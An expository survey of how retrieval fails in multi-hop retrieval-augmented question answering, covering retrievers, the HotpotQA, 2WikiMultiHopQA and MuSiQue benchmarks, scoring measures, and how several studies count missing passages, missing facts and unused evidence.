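# Retrieval failure in retrieval-augmented question answering, and recovery by iterative note-taking

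## How retrieval-augmented question answering works

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a search program called the retriever selects a few short passages, usually one paragraph each, from a collection of text, and a language model uses them to answer a question. This helps because no model retains everything in its training data, and because readers can check the answer against the passages. It also makes the answer depend on the search. When the retriever misses the passage with the needed fact, the model guesses, answers from its training, or replies that it has no information. The retriever is more likely to miss a needed passage when a question requires chaining several facts. Some newer systems try to recover by searching again and keeping running notes on what they have found and what is still missing.

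### From question to answer

*DeepNote* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares its note-taking system with a baseline that searches only once. One of the baseline's test questions was "What city was the author of Neighbors born in?", which comes from MuSiQue, a public set of test questions.

The plain system sends the question unchanged to the retriever as the query. The retriever scores how well each passage in the collection matches the query and returns the k highest-scoring passages, called the "top-k". Wang and colleagues set k to 5 in their main experiments, and their collection for MuSiQue held 430,139 documents, so the retriever returned about one in 86,000. The system then copies the retrieved passages and the question into a prompt, along with an instruction, such as to give only the answer. The language model reads the prompt and writes a reply.

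Here the reply was "Not mentioned", although the correct answer is Clatskanie, a town in Oregon. The reply fits what the search had probably found. The note-taking system starts from the same query, and its first note records an article on the short story "Neighbors" that names Raymond Carver as the author. The note contains nothing about Carver's birthplace.

Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, makes the search more likely to find the right passage but also adds irrelevant text to the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried k of 3, 5 and 7 with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. With a single search, accuracy on another benchmark, HotpotQA, rose from 42.2% to 44.6% to 45.4%. The same increases in k made almost no difference on MuSiQue, where accuracy went from 11.4% to 11.6% to 10.4%. The last drop amounts to six of the 500 questions tested.

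### Three ways to rank passages

BM25, the standard word-matching method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages score somewhat lower because of their length. BM25 is fast and handles exact names well, but it cannot match "birthplace" with "born in". The Neighbors question poses a bigger problem because the query does not contain "Carver", the word that would single out the right article.

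Search by embeddings compares meanings instead of words. A neural network, the encoder, turns each text into a long list of numbers (its embedding), and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, write the whole search as one line:

$$R(q) = \mathrm{TopK}_{c \in C}\, \cos(\phi(q), \phi(c))$$

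Here q is the query, C the collection, c one passage in it and φ the encoder. The cosine is highest when two vectors point in the same direction, and TopK keeps the k passages with the highest cosines.

Reranking adds a second pass. The retriever fetches a larger set of candidates, and a slower model reads the query together with each candidate and reorders them. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) fetched 20 candidates for this purpose in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. A reranker can move a good passage from 15th place to first, but it cannot add a passage that the first pass left out.

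The choice between matching words and comparing embeddings makes a fairly small difference. Mo and colleagues ran the same system on all 2,417 MuSiQue development questions and got 51.9% right with BM25, which matches words, and 51.2% with Contriever, which compares embeddings. Wang and colleagues gained 0.8 to 3.4 points by replacing BM25 with embeddings in their note-taking system. Both systems search several times per question, which may even out the differences between retrievers.

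### Multi-hop questions and bridge entities

The Neighbors question is a multi-hop question because answering it requires combining two or more facts. Finding each fact is a hop. The first hop is finding who wrote "Neighbors" (Raymond Carver), and the second is finding where he was born (Clatskanie). Carver is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing identified in one hop and looked up in the next.

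The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader has to identify Thom Yorke before looking up his birthday. In both examples, the question doesn't name the bridge entity, so it provides few useful search terms for the second hop. Wang and colleagues' note-taking system found Clatskanie on its second search, once it had Carver's name to search with.

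Some multi-hop questions have no hidden bridge entity. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" also requires two facts, but it names both people, so one search can look for both.

### The three benchmarks

Most experiments on multi-hop retrieval use HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. All three draw on Wikipedia and label the gold passages for each question, which are the passages that the benchmark's makers judged to contain the needed facts. These labels let researchers check the search separately from the answer.

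| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 112,779 | 192,606 | 24,814 |
| Hops | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Gold passages per question | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Passages supplied with each question | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reasoning steps supplied | supporting sentences | supporting sentences and fact triples | sub-questions with their answers |

To build **HotpotQA**, Yang and colleagues paired Wikipedia articles using the links in their first paragraphs. They showed each pair of paragraphs to paid online workers, who wrote a question that needed both and marked the sentences that supported the answer. For comparison questions, they paired entries from 42 hand-picked lists of similar things. About 80% of the questions are bridge questions and 20% are comparisons, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). In the benchmark's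 easy setting, the system gets the two gold passages mixed with eight distractors, which are similar-looking passages that do not help. In the hard setting, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. Yang and colleagues' own model had an F1, a word-overlap score out of 100, of 58.3 in the easy setting and 34.4 in the hard one.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced **2WikiMultiHopQA**, whose questions were generated from templates. The templates used Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln), and chained two triples through a shared entity. Some questions replace the two relations with a single one, such as "maternal grandfather" for a mother's father, so the wording doesn't reveal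 the middle step. The four-hop questions compare two things using a linked entity for each, such as which of two films has the older director. Each question comes with the triples that make up its reasoning path.

Ho and colleagues matched Wikidata facts to passages by checking only that the second entity's name appears in the passage, so the passage sometimes does not state the fact. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, but the matched sentence says only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. They found eight such mismatches in a random sample of 100. For those questions, the fact is missing even when the search finds all the gold passages.

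*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, joining two wherever the answer to one is a named entity in the other. Workers then rewrote each chain as one natural question. For example, answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Because the questions were built from these chains, the dataset includes every sub-question with its answer and gold passage. A later sub-question can refer to an earlier answer with a placeholder, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, so the second hop of the Neighbors question would ask for the birthplace of "#1". HotpotQA has no such sub-questions, which makes it harder to locate the hop where a search failed. A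 second version of MuSiQue also pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, in which none of the supplied passages contains the answer to one of the sub-questions.

Trivedi and colleagues took these steps because many earlier multi-hop questions have shortcuts. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is meant to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, first, but it can skip that hop because only one person in the supplied passages is best known for a satirical novel. To test for such shortcuts, they used a model that saw one passage per question. It reached an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 32.0 on MuSiQue. Yang and colleagues had judged only about 6% of a HotpotQA sample answerable from one paragraph. The two findings are compatible, since a question can need two paragraphs in principle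 and still be easy to guess from one when only ten are supplied. The shortcut should be weaker in a search over millions of passages, because they would include many more satirical novelists.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark, because the collections searched can differ greatly in size. For HotpotQA, Wang and colleagues searched 5.2 million documents, while Jonah and colleagues searched 2,964 paragraphs. Comparisons within one paper are much more reliable.

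### Scoring the answer

Four measures are common. Exact match gives a point only if the reply equals the gold answer, usually after the scoring program has removed capitals and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. With precision P as the share of the reply's words that occur in the gold answer, and recall R as the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the reply,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

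Trivedi and colleagues give the example of the reply "President Barack Obama" scored against the gold answer "Barack Obama": precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Substring match gives a point if the gold answer appears anywhere in the reply. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both substring match and the fourth measure, in which a second language model judges whether the reply means the same as the gold answer.

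The measures can disagree sharply. One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks where Anna of Pomerania's father died, and the gold answer is "Stettin". Wang and colleagues' system replied "Stettin (also known as Szczecin in Polish)". Exact match scores this reply 0. One of its seven words is in the gold answer, so P is 1/7, R is 1 and F1 is 0.25. Substring match scores it 1, and a language-model judge should also accept it. The wrong reply "Not Stettin but Wolgast" would also score 1 under substring match, and its F1 would be 0.4, higher than the correct reply's. Verbose systems score much lower under exact match than under looser measures. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-4o-mini with Wang and colleagues' notes scored 52.6% by exact match and 66.2% by the looser measure they call accuracy.

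A judge model avoids most of these accidents, and Mo and colleagues chose one so that "Nolan" would count for "Christopher Nolan". A judge needs to be checked against human judgments, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on 200 examples (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). It gives the same figure, also on 200 examples, for judging whether passages contain a fact, so it is unclear whether the answer judge was checked separately.

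All of these measures handle "No information" answers poorly. On most questions such a reply scores 0, the same as a confident error, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. On yes/no questions, a plain substring test can even mark the reply correct when the gold answer is "no", because "No information" contains that word. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, 31.2% of the answers are yes or no, and Ho and colleagues balanced the two, so this could affect roughly 15% of the questions unless the scoring program guards against it.

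### Right answers after a failed search

A correct answer does not prove that the search worked, because language models also have parametric knowledge, which is what they remember from training. Wang and colleagues measured it by asking questions with no search. GPT-4o-mini got 31.8% right on HotpotQA, 30.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7.8% on MuSiQue. One search raised these figures to 44.0%, 40.4% and 10.6%. On HotpotQA, memory and guessing alone therefore gave the model almost three quarters of its score with a search. Larger models remember more. Without search, Llama 3.1 scored 22.6% on HotpotQA in its 8B version and 32.2% in its 70B version. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these, so the problem has probably grown.

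Jonah and colleagues sorted questions by whether the search had returned all the gold evidence. They tested four models on 50 HotpotQA bridge questions with k = 3, and told the models to answer only from the supplied text or abstain. The search found the full evidence for only 22% of the questions. The models were still right 34.6% of the time on the rest, so more than half of all correct answers came from questions with incomplete evidence. Some of these answers may have come from partial clues in the passages rather than from memory. On comparison questions with incomplete evidence, accuracy was 71.4%, but that group had only seven questions, and a model that picks one of two names at random will be right about half the time.

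A comparison test used 1,000 pages from PubLayNet, a collection of page images from scientific articles, which models are less likely to have memorized. Accuracy without the full evidence was zero, as one would expect if memory explains the HotpotQA figures, but the other reported numbers imply that this zero is based on about three questions.

Leakage, where a benchmark's questions, answers or source text have entered a model's training data, makes all this worse. The model can then answer correctly even when the search finds nothing useful, so a poor retriever looks as good as a strong one. Trivedi and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by rebuilding MuSiQue with an ordinary random split, which let training and test questions share sub-questions, answers and passages. Their standard model's F1 rose from 42.3 to 87.3, and the F1 of a model given the passages but not the question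 rose from 3.4 to 69.5.

The published MuSiQue excludes such overlaps between training and test questions, and it drops chains whose first sub-question a model could answer without any passage. But the filtering used models from around 2020, and the benchmark has been public since 2021, so the filter can't account for what newer models have learned since. It is safer to report how often the search returned every gold passage, as Jonah and colleagues do, and to give accuracy separately for the questions where it did and where it did not.

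## What counts as a retrieval failure, and how common it is

Researchers have started to separate three kinds of failure, because counting the gold passages a search returns misses two problems. The model can lack a fact it needs even when the search returns every gold passage, and it can also answer wrongly with every fact in its prompt.

The Neighbors question can illustrate all three kinds of failure. The reply "Not mentioned" probably came from a missing passage, meaning that the search never returned the gold passage for the second hop, Raymond Carver's birthplace. If the search had returned Carver's article but the article discussed only his books, the failure would have been a missing fact. If the search had returned both articles, Carver's had given Clatskanie as his birthplace, and the model had replied "Portland", the failure would have been unused evidence.

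Missing passages and missing facts occur at individual hops, so a four-hop question can have several of each. Unused evidence applies to the answer as a whole, because it requires every hop to have its fact. A better search can fix a missing passage, but it helps with a missing fact only if another passage in the collection states that fact, and it does nothing for unused evidence.

### Borderline cases

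The simplest automatic test of whether a fact was retrieved is to search the retrieved text for the answer's words. The Rakel Dink passage in 2WikiMultiHopQA meets this test because it contains her husband's name, but it does not state that they were married, so the fact needed for that hop is missing.

Mo and colleagues measured how often the two come apart on MuSiQue. The expected answer to a hop appeared somewhere in the retrieved text for 59.8% of hops, but a language-model judge found the fact itself for only 49.1%. The difference of 10.7 points understates the problem, because string matching makes errors in both directions and they partly cancel. The paper also reports that string matching agreed with the judge on 80.8% of hops, which is enough to work out each error. Let a be the share of hops where the words appeared without the fact, and b the share where the judge found the fact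 without the expected words:

$$a - b = 10.7, \qquad a + b = 100 - 80.8 = 19.2$$

This gives *a* ≈ 15% and *b* ≈ 4%. So when the retrieved text contains the answer's words, it lacks the fact about a quarter of the time.

Gold labels can also make the opposite error, marking a retrieval as failed when it found the needed fact. Benchmark makers usually mark one passage per hop, but other Wikipedia articles may contain the same fact. An article on Clatskanie, for example, might also mention that Carver was born there. Mo and colleagues' judge found the needed fact in 468 of the 3,129 hops (15%) where the current search had not returned the gold passage. It makes little sense to count these hops as retrieval failures. If the other hops also have their facts and the answer is still wrong, the error is unused evidence.

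Scores based only on gold labels cannot make this allowance. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) uses a strict version, in which a search scores one if it returns the complete official set of evidence and zero otherwise. The paper acknowledges that this does not test whether the labels cover all the evidence that would be enough. A search that misses one gold item also scores zero, the same as one that misses all of them.

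Text that only implies a fact is harder to classify. Mo and colleagues told their judge to accept answers that the text implies or paraphrases, and to allow "minor inference". That seems reasonable, but the instruction doesn't specify how much inference counts as minor.

### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, offer a more careful rule. They set aside gold passages and gold answers, and ask whether the retrieved text as a whole could support an answer. With Q as the question and C as the retrieved text (the context), their definition is:

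$$(Q, C) \text{ is sufficient} \iff \exists A' : A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

A plausible answer is one of the right type, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, whether or not it is correct. If a retrieved passage wrongly gave Carver's birthplace as Portland, the context would be sufficient, and a model that answered "Portland" would have followed the evidence it was given but been marked wrong. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately. A running system does not know the right answer, so it can only use a test that works without it. The definition also makes the results less sensitive to mistakes in a benchmark's gold answers. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

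When judging whether a context is sufficient to answer a multi-hop question, a reader may combine stated facts but may not add a connection that the text lacks. For example, a statement that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to determine where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Context can be sufficient even if the reader needs some background knowledge to answer the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, Joren and colleagues count the context as sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

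Two of their other examples show how hard it can be to separate sufficient from insufficient text. One question asks when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text names the British Railways Board as the publisher and gives its years of operation as 1963 to 2001, and they rate it sufficient. Another question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text describes this as a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse in cartoons. They rate it insufficient because a reader has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, but a judge told to allow minor inference could easily accept both texts.

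To apply the definition to many cases, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to rate them. With one worked example in its prompt, the model matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Searching for the gold answer's words matched the human labels on 81%.

They then rated 500 MuSiQue questions, each with the 20 passages that the benchmark supplies, and found the context insufficient for 55.4% of them. This is odd, because the supplied passages include all the gold ones. They cut the text at 6,000 tokens (word pieces), but that does not explain the result, because raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Missing facts probably account for part of the result, and a rater that is too strict on long chains may account for another part. The 115 test cases came from four other question sets, so the 93% may not hold for MuSiQue.

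### Unreachable and unasked passages

When a passage is missing, the retriever may be unable to find it, or the system may never have sent a query that would find it. Wei and colleagues call these passages unreachable and unasked. Write R(u; K) for the passages that retriever R returns from collection K for the query u, and let p be a gold passage that never arrived. Then

$$\text{unreachable: } p \notin R(u; K) \text{ for every query } u \text{ the system could have sent}$$

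$$\text{unasked: } p \in R(u; K) \text{ for some such } u, \text{ but the system never sent it}$$

One example is the question "Who married the publisher of abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the expected answer is his second wife, Helen Pitts Douglass. A search agent (a language model that decides for itself what to search for) first searched for "The North Star, publisher, married". One of the top results mentioned William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but did not publish it. The agent then searched for Nell's wife and never got back to Douglass. It missed the passage on Douglass's marriage because it never searched for it. The same retriever returned that passage to a second agent that had noted Douglass's name.

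A failed run alone does not show which of the two causes was responsible, because the passage is missing either way. If another search with the same retriever and collection returns the passage, it was reachable. But even a hundred more failed searches would not prove it unreachable, because the next one might find it. Wei and colleagues also warn that if a new search strategy leaves fewer missing passages overall, the drop does not show how many of the old ones were unasked, because the two systems can fail on different questions.

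Whether a passage counts as unreachable or unasked depends on which queries the system could have sent. A query that copied the passage's own first sentence would find almost anything in the collection, so if such queries count, hardly any passage is unreachable unless the collection lacks it. It is fairer to count only queries that the system could write from the question and what it has found so far. By that standard, the Clatskanie passage was still probably unasked, since a search for Carver by name found the birthplace.

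The fix depends on why the passage was missed. Better embeddings may help if a query asked for the passage but the retriever couldn't find it. If no query asked for it, the system needs to keep track of the information it still has to find.

### Counting failures hop by hop

Mo and colleagues made the most detailed count of retrieval failures, covering 6,404 hops from the 2,417 MuSiQue development questions. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, broke each question into sub-questions of its own, and BM25 fetched three passages for each sub-question from a collection of 507,494. At each hop, the researchers pooled the passages retrieved so far, removed duplicates, and asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the text answered MuSiQue's official sub-question, without showing it the expected answer.

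In 12 of this judge's 16 disagreements with human labels, people marked the sub-question as answered by the text and the judge marked it as unanswered, so the count probably overstates somewhat how many facts were missing.

The gold passage was missing at 1,962 hops (30.7%). At another 1,749 hops (27.3%), the passage was retrieved but the fact was missing. The second group made up 47% of deficient hops. Mo and colleagues conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the failures unresolved.

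An appendix to the same paper leads to a very different split. There, a gold passage counts as retrieved only if the current hop's own search returned it, and the number of missing facts drops to 598. The last column below is calculated by subtraction and does not appear in the paper.

| Hops | Gold passage from any search so far | Gold passage from the current search only | Added by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
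| Gold passage retrieved | 4,439 | 3,275 | 1,164 |
| Judge found the fact | 2,690 | 2,677 | 13 |
| Judge did not find the fact | 1,749 | 598 | 1,151 |

The judge found the fact 82% of the time when the current search returned the gold passage, but in only about 13 of 1,164 hops (1%) when an earlier search had returned it. The pooled text contains the passage in both cases, so the rates should be about the same. Something other than the content of the passages must be causing the difference.

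Mo and colleagues report both counts but do not explain the gap. Perhaps the judge was never given the passages included in the pooled count, which could happen if its prompt contained only the current search's results or if the pool also contained passages from later searches. The pooled count may also have included a gold passage from the wrong hop. The article naming Carver as the author of "Neighbors" would then count as the gold passage for the birthplace hop too, although it does not give his birthplace. Neither explanation fully accounts for a rate as low as 1%, because the judge found the fact 15% of the time even at hops where the current search had missed the gold passage.

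The smaller count, which puts missing facts at 9.3% of hops and 16% of deficiencies, looks more trustworthy. According to the paper's main text, missing facts stay at around 9% at every hop depth, and rates near 9% cannot average out to 27.3%. The 9.3% figure is also close to the eight mismatches Ho and colleagues found in their sample of 100 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, although that is a different benchmark.

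Even with a perfect retriever, more than 9% of hops would lack their fact, because some of the gold passages that the current search misses would lack it too. At hops where the current search returned the gold passage, the judge failed to find the fact 18% of the time. If that rate held for every hop, about 18% of hops would still lack their fact, compared with 51% now, so perfect retrieval would leave roughly a third of the deficient hops unresolved.

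Missing facts seem to come mostly from the passages (or from the judge's strictness), not from the choice of retriever. When Mo and colleagues replaced BM25 with Contriever, the smaller count rose from 598 to 725. At hops where both retrievers found the gold passage, 77% of the facts missing with BM25 were also missing with Contriever. The researchers then checked every passage in the collection that contained the answer's words. In 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases, none of these passages stated the fact, which would explain why searching again did not help at these hops. This check could miss a passage that states the fact using a different name for the answer.

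Some gold passages lack their facts even though MuSiQue's makers built the questions from existing single-hop questions. One likely source of these errors is the 2,304 sub-questions (36%) that MuSiQue stores in a shorthand taken from database triples, such as "Learjet 60 ≫ manufacturer". If someone matched triples to passages automatically, that could have introduced errors like the Rakel Dink one. This is a guess, because Mo and colleagues do not break down missing facts by type of sub-question.

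Missing facts are less common in some other data. On HotpotQA, they affected 3.1% of hops with one retriever and 4.5% with the other. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the rate was 2.7% for comparison questions but 16.6% for multi-step ones.

### Unused evidence in chemistry questions

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) points to a different main cause. The study tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. The questions come from chemistry preprints, Wikipedia and PubChem, a database of chemical compounds. Each model could search up to five times and got ten passages per search. After each search, it either wrote a partial answer and a new query or gave its final answer. A language model then checked each run against the benchmark's official reasoning path.

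The auditor recorded a coverage gap when at least one hop had no retrieved passage about its key entity or relationship. Gaps occurred in 16% of runs on average, from 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 29% for GPT-5, which often stopped early.

To limit the effect of parametric knowledge, Astaraki and colleagues compared accuracy only on questions that a model had failed without any retrieved text. Accuracy was 77.9% when every hop was covered and 49.2% when there was a gap. The gap may not cause the whole 28.7-point difference, because hard questions are likely to produce both more gaps and more errors.

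The models still correctly answered about half of the questions that had a gap. Some hops are not really needed. One three-hop question asked for a type of compound. The system retrieved text for the first and last hops but nothing on the helicene (a spiral-shaped molecule) that linked them, and it still gave the right answer, a coordination polymer.

The researchers use "composition failure" to mean a wrong answer given when the evidence was retrieved but not used. On average, 87.3% of wrong answers fell into this group, ranging from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 95.6% for Mistral Large. The test is loose, however, because it requires only that the correct entity or claim appeared somewhere in the retrieved text, even if the search missed another hop entirely.

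When the researchers excluded runs with a coverage gap, the figure was 58.6%. This appears to be a share of all wrong answers, because gaps were too rare for the two figures to be consistent otherwise. So in about 29% of wrong answers, the text contained the correct answer but the search had missed at least one hop. The model lacked at least one fact it needed in these cases, so they don't count as unused evidence in the stricter sense.

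Even the 58.6% is probably too high, because a hop could count as covered when the text only mentioned its key entity. Under the auditor's instructions, a mention in the model's own search query could also count. In one example, the question was which field of study would investigate a reaction in which a uranium compound leads to the formation of peroxides, and the expected answer was "uranium chemistry". The model answered "actinide chemistry", a broader field that includes it, although a retrieved sentence described the uranyl ion as central to uranium chemistry. Astaraki and colleagues classify this as unused evidence, but a judge looking for the specific fact might have called it a missing fact, since the quoted sentence does not mention peroxides. A lenient scorer might even have accepted the answer.

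### Missing passages in wrong answers

Wei and colleagues got almost the opposite result on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. They examined the wrong answers of A-RAG, a baseline search agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The agent missed at least one gold passage in 382 of 551 wrong answers (69.3%) with one embedding model and 383 of 577 (66.4%) with another. It retrieved every gold passage and still failed without abstaining in only 9.4% and 7.8% of the wrong answers, respectively.

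Two details of the method affect these figures in opposite directions. Each wrong answer got only one label, and the researchers applied the labels in a fixed order. Before checking for missing passages, they set aside answers that the judge marked wrong even though they contained the gold answer's words, and then answers in which the agent gave up. With the first embedding model, this removed 117 wrong answers. If all of them also lacked a gold passage, the share of wrong answers with a missing gold passage would be 91% instead of 69%.

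The other detail could make the figures too high. The researchers looked for a matching 40-character string in the search collection to see whether the agent had retrieved a gold paragraph, but found one for only 87.9% of the paragraphs. Taken literally, their formula counts the unmatched paragraphs as never retrieved, whatever the agent did. If these are spread evenly, about 29% of the questions have at least one, and many wrong answers to those questions would be attributed to missing passages. The method also doesn't count a fact as retrieved when a different passage supplies it.

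### Why the figures disagree

The main results look hard to reconcile:

| Study | Questions | Share of | Missing passage | Missing fact | Unused evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues, all searches so far | MuSiQue | all hops | 30.7% | 27.3% | not counted |
| Mo and colleagues, current search only | MuSiQue | all hops | 48.9% | 9.3% | not counted |
| Wei and colleagues, two embedding models | MuSiQue | wrong answers | 69.3% and 66.4% | not separated | 9.4% and 7.8% |
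| Astaraki and colleagues | chemistry | wrong answers | not given | not separated | 87.3%, or 58.6% with every hop covered |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Suppose a system answers the Neighbors question with "Portland". It retrieved a passage giving Carver's birthplace as Clatskanie but not the article naming him as the author. Astaraki and colleagues would call this unused evidence because the correct answer was in the retrieved text, while Wei and colleagues would call it missing evidence because a gold passage was not retrieved. Mo and colleagues would record a missing passage for one hop and a present fact for the other. The same run could therefore count toward the 87.3% in one study and the 69.3% in another.

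The studies also differ in their retrieval systems, collections and models. The chemistry models could retrieve up to 50 passages of about 220 words each, so the correct answer had many chances to appear, along with plenty of similar-looking wrong ones. Mo and colleagues' system retrieved three passages per step from a collection of half a million. The chemistry study included some of the strongest models of 2025, while the two MuSiQue studies used small models that were probably worse at choosing what to search for.

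The choice between hops and questions has a surprisingly large effect. If each hop has a 30.7% chance of missing its gold passage, and the hops are independent, the chance that an n-hop question misses at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.307)^n$$

If each hop has an independent 31% chance of a retrieval miss, at least one miss occurs in 52% of two-hop questions, 67% of three-hop questions and 77% of four-hop questions, or about 61% across MuSiQue's mix. The real figure is probably lower, because one lost bridge entity can spoil several later hops, so misses tend to fall on the same questions. Wei and colleagues, however, counted only wrong answers, which are more likely to have something missing. A miss rate of 31% per hop and a rate of 66 to 69% among wrong answers could therefore describe similar search performance.

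The same calculation makes Joren and colleagues' result less surprising. If 18% of gold passages lack their fact, about 41% of MuSiQue questions would have at least one missing fact even when the system has every gold passage. That would account for most of the 55.4% that they rated insufficient, and an overly strict rater could account for the rest.

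## Why multi-hop questions make missing evidence more likely

When a question has four hops, a search can miss evidence at any of them. The hops also depend on each other, so if the system fails to find a bridge entity, or picks the wrong one, its later searches are likely to miss evidence too.

### Passages that the question does not describe

Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, give the example of a MuSiQue question about which station Greyhound buses use in the city where the performer of the album *Darlings* formed his band. The performer is Kevin Drew, his band formed in Toronto, and the buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. Neither Drew nor Toronto appears in the question, so a search using the question's words returned passages about greyhound dogs, a model of Greyhound coach and a person named Darling.

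Some systems try to avoid this problem by linking passages in advance through the entities they mention. One of these, HippoRAG 2, found information about Kevin Drew but nothing about his band or Toronto, and it answered from a passage about Greyhound in Philadelphia.

Iterative systems split the question into sub-questions and search for each in turn, using the answer to one as the bridge entity for the next. This works only if the next query includes that entity's name.

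### Sub-questions that lose the name

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* that sub-questions often don't name the bridge entity, which links one hop to the next. A model that writes all its sub-questions at the start hasn't yet identified that entity, so it writes "this author" or "this place" instead, and the retriever has no name to match. Zhu and colleagues call this the lost-in-retrieval problem.

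One MuSiQue example asks which region John Phan's birthplace is in, and identifies the country only as the home of S-Fone, a mobile operator. The first search correctly found his birthplace, Da Nang, Vietnam. The next sub-question was "In which region of S-Fone is this place located?" The only name in it was S-Fone, so the search returned an article about the company, and the model answered "Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam". Replacing "this place" with "Da Nang, Vietnam" led the search to the right answer, South Central Coast.

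To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues compared recall in the top two results, meaning the share of the needed text that each search returned there:

| Query | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 55.5% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Second sub-question, as first written | 40.9% | 49.9% | 49.2% |
| Second sub-question, with the name restored | 58.8% | 54.3% | 61.8% |

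On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, the second search did better than the first once its query included the name, so the missing name seems to explain the second hop's whole disadvantage on these two benchmarks. Each benchmark's collection had only around 2,000 passages, and a name may narrow the search less in a collection of millions.

Restoring names also improved the answers. When the researchers removed this step from their system, ChainRAG, its F1 on MuSiQue fell from 50.5 to 38.2. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it fell only from 62.6 to 59.7, because many of that benchmark's questions split into two independent sub-questions.

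ChainRAG restores the right name 79.3% of the time on average, according to Lee and Lim (2026) in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*. A four-hop chain can need three restorations, and at that rate all three would succeed only about half the time. Lee and Lim's own system avoids restoration by writing the next sub-question only after answering the current one.

Waiting for each answer before writing the next sub-question doesn't help if the model still asks for two things at once. Kang and Li's system writes one sub-question at a time, but it sometimes asked for the birth date of a film's director before it had found the director's name. On 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that compare two films through their directors, 38% of these nested sub-questions got no answer, compared with 4% of sub-questions that asked for a single relation.

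The name can also be missing even when the search succeeds. Some systems retrieve single sentences instead of paragraphs, and a sentence such as "He won the Academy Award" is little use if the model can't tell who "he" is. When Lee and Lim kept the retrieved sentences the same but put the name of the source passage's subject in front of each one, exact match rose by 9.2 points on MuSiQue, 9.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5.2 on HotpotQA.

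### Wrong bridge entities

A query can also contain a name that belongs to the wrong entity. One MuSiQue question asks when a city elected its first black mayor, and describes the city only as the headquarters of the company that makes Barton Premium Blend, a whiskey. The company is Sazerac, the city is New Orleans and the answer is the 1970s. In Self-Ask, an older method, the model writes its own follow-up questions. Here it wrote one about the city without first identifying the company. It got Bardstown, Kentucky, and its final answer was "Information not available". Kang and Li's system found the needed fact in the collection with a query about New Orleans.

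An early sign of how common this is came from Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*. Their system, ITER-RETGEN, searches with the question, drafts a full answer with its reasoning, and then searches again with the question and the draft together. They read through 20 HotpotQA questions that it had failed after two rounds:

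| What went wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| Completely wrong reasoning in the first round misled the second search | 10 |
| The first-round reasoning was partly right, but the second search missed the rest | 3 |
| The system had all the evidence and reasoned wrongly | 2 |
| The answer was right but the scoring marked it wrong | 5 |

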